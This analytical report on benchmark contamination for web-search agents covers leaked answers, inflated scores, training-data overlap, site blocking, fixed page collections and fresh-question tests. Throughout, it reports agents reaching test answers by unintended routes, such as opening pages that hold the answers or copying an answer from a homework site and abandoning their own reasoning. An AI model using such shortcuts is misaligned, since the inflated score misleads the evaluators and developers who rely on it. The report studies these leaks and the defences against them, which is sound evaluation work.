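On Humanity's Last Exam, three of the 149 answers leaked, and the agent got all three of those questions right. It got 34 of the other 146 right, or 23.3 percent, so the leaks inflated its score by 0.020 × (100 − 23.3) = 1.5 points. On MedMCQA, 24.3 percent of the answers leaked. The agent scored 94.9 percent on those questions and 84.7 percent on the rest, so the inflation was 0.243 × (94.9 − 84.7) = 2.5 points. MedMCQA had 12 times the share of leaks but only one more point of inflation, because the agent could answer most of its questions anyway. On the other four tests, the same calculation gives less than half a point.

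Leaked answers raise scores most on hard tests, where agents would otherwise miss more questions. Suppose an agent would score 40 percent on BrowseComp without leaks, but finds leaked answers to 3 percent of the questions and gets all of those right. Its score rises by 0.03 × (100 − 40) = 1.8 points, or about 23 questions. QUEST-35B's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch is only slightly larger.

The formula assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the others, and only a second run without the leaks can test that. Anthropic reran questions this way on BrowseComp for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6. An improved check had found 11 answers that a team of agents reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources and ran those questions again, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent, a difference of three questions out of 1,266. Marking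 all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score almost four times as much.

Wang and colleagues also ran three commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions.

| Agent | Questions with a leaked answer | Score with search | Score without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60 | 99 | 97 |
| Step Deep Research | 9 | 93 | 92 |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0 | 87 | Not available |

Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the answers to most of the test, but searching raised its score by only two questions. It had already scored 97 without search, which left little room to improve. That score may also reflect an earlier leak, since MedQA dates from 2020 and its questions could have been in the model's training data.

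### Test questions in the training data

When test answers leak into the training data, the agent already has them in its parameters. The leak therefore doesn't show up in the agent's trajectory, and blocking websites during the test doesn't prevent it.

Training data can give away a test without containing an exact copy of it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that a model may have read the source document behind a question, or so many questions of the same pattern that it no longer needs the intended reasoning. Keeping the test private does not prevent either problem. Programs that look for matching text also miss paraphrased questions. In one experiment they cite, training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

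*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent general models on BrowseComp without tools to see how much they could answer from memory. Each got between 20.4 and 44.5 percent of the questions right at least once in four attempts. Many of those answers may come from broad training data rather than leaked questions, because BrowseComp asks about fixed historical facts. Either way, a high BrowseComp score partly measures what the model learned before the test.

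The agents' papers do little to rule out overlap between training and test questions. *DeepResearcher* (2025) describes a contamination procedure that removes training questions the model can already answer without searching. This makes the model practise searching, but it does not compare the training questions with the test. Wu and colleagues' WebDancer paper describes no comparison between its 100,000 questions and GAIA or WebWalkerQA. Xie and colleagues started QUEST's tasks from trending search terms, which are unlikely to lead to BrowseComp's obscure subjects, though a direct check would be better evidence.

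Overlap between training and test questions is harder to trace when training sets reuse each other's data. According to *MiroThinker* (2025), MiroMind's training set, MiroVerse, includes questions from WebDancer, WebShaper and WebWalkerQA-Silver, whose name suggests it is closely related to the WebWalkerQA test. OpenResearcher drew its questions from MiroVerse. A test question in any of these sets could have passed into the next one.

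Some papers disclose a deliberate overlap between their training data and a benchmark. *DAGent* (2026), which describes an agent that plans its research before searching, splits BrowseComp-Plus into 680 questions for training and 150 for testing. This split is fair for reporting scores on BrowseComp-Plus. But the 680 training questions come from the original BrowseComp and make up more than half of it, so an agent trained on them could not fairly report a score on the full BrowseComp test.

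### WebDancer's memorisation test

Wu and colleagues deliberately tried to make a seven-billion-parameter model overfit by training it on 69 GAIA solutions ten times over. They used greedy decoding, which means the model always writes its most probable next token. The model still scored only 37.4 percent on the same set, which they took as a sign of how hard it is to get stable behaviour on open-ended web tasks.

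The result shows that an agent does not reliably repeat a search it copied in training. The search engine may return different pages from those in the training example, and fine-tuning gives little weight to the final answer because it is only a few tokens long.

The memorisation test does not show that leaked questions are harmless. WebDancer's full training raised a model of the same size only from 18.4 to 31.0 percent on GAIA's text-only questions. If the memorisation test used those questions, training on 69 leaked solutions raised the score more than training on thousands of legitimate ones followed by reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues also did not train a control model on 69 solutions to other questions, which would show how much of the gain came from memory and how much from learning the format.

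The test also does not cover the more common kind of leak. A question and its answer may appear together many times in a base model's original training data, and the pair should be easier to memorise than a search of many steps.

### Blocking known sites

The simplest remedy is to stop the agent from opening sites that host tests.

| Evaluation | Sites blocked |
|---|---|
| MiroThinker | Hugging Face |
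| Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | A list that Anthropic updates when it finds leaks |
| WebDancer | None described |
| OpenResearcher on BrowseComp-Plus | Not applicable, since the agent searches stored pages |
| WebSailor, Tongyi DeepResearch, QUEST, DR Tulu 2, and OpenResearcher on the live web | Unclear |

MiroMind disabled Hugging Face in both its search tool and its page reader to prevent agents from looking up the answers. Outsiders can check the released code for QUEST, OpenResearcher and DR Tulu 2 for a similar rule. When Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch with Google results and the page-fetching service Jina, it reached leaked answers. Alibaba may have used other settings in its own tests.

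A list of blocked sites is never complete. Wang and colleagues report a case in which Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and abandoned its own reasoning. Blocking can also remove legitimate evidence. GitHub, for example, hosts both copies of tests and documentation that an agent might need to answer a question about software.

Test makers can try to protect their files instead. Some add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Others require users to request access. Han and colleagues found copies on Hugging Face with the canary string removed, and open copies of tests whose official versions were restricted.

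### Fixed collections

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of pages, so an agent can find a copy of the test only if the collection contains one. That is unlikely, but it is possible because Chen and colleagues took the misleading pages from Google results. Anyone can search the collection to check.

Limiting an agent to certain sources doesn't prevent leaks if the test was drawn from those sources. Valyu's agent, which searches curated collections, found no leaked answers to MedQA. But when Wang and colleagues gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, which is based on abstracts in the medical database PubMed, it encountered leaks on 65 of them by one count in their paper and 78 by another.

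Using stored pages also doesn't stop models from answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and had six models search the rest. On average, the models correctly answered 6.2 percent of the questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1 percent without search. They had known many of the answers but gave them up after reading misleading pages. A normal BrowseComp-Plus score therefore includes both answers the model remembered and answers it found, in proportions that differ between models.

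### Fresh questions

A model's training data cannot contain the answer to a question about events that happened after the data was collected. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions written by people, each depending on a fact published in the 90 days before the test was built. The writers avoided famous events and chose subjects such as software flaws, sports results and earthquakes. Without tools, every model scored under 2 percent.

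With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent on the new test, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones. The models' ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 moving from last on BrowseComp to sixth on the new test, though some of the movement is probably chance with only 335 questions.

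*LiveBrowseComp*'s questions quickly lose their value as a test because they are on Hugging Face, where agents can find them and developers can train on them. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) deals with this by having three cooperating agents write new questions, 400 in English and 400 in Chinese, to replace old ones. That brings back the problem of machine-written questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. Each new edition is also a different test, so a score from June cannot be compared with one from December unless someone reruns both agents on the same edition.

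### Publishing the trajectories

A leak during a search happens in a particular run, so the test's makers cannot certify that a score is free of it. Angulo and colleagues therefore want each score to come with its own statement about contamination, in which "unknown" is an acceptable entry. They examined 41 documents that report or discuss test results and found none that covered every type of contamination. Their form needs improvement, since two outside readers who applied their criteria to the same documents often disagreed.

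Full trajectories are stronger evidence than a statement about leaks, because outsiders can search them for copied test questions. Li and colleagues released the trajectories they used to train OpenResearcher, but checking its scores requires the trajectories from its test runs. For Gemini Deep Research, Wang and colleagues had only the addresses of visited pages and a summary, so they had to match pages to questions and confirm each leak by hand.

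However, publishing agents' logs creates new leaks. A log of attempts at all 1,266 BrowseComp questions contains the whole test and correct answers to many of the questions, and the next agent may find it. Developers could restrict access to the logs, but Han and colleagues' experience with restricted datasets suggests that someone would eventually post an open copy.
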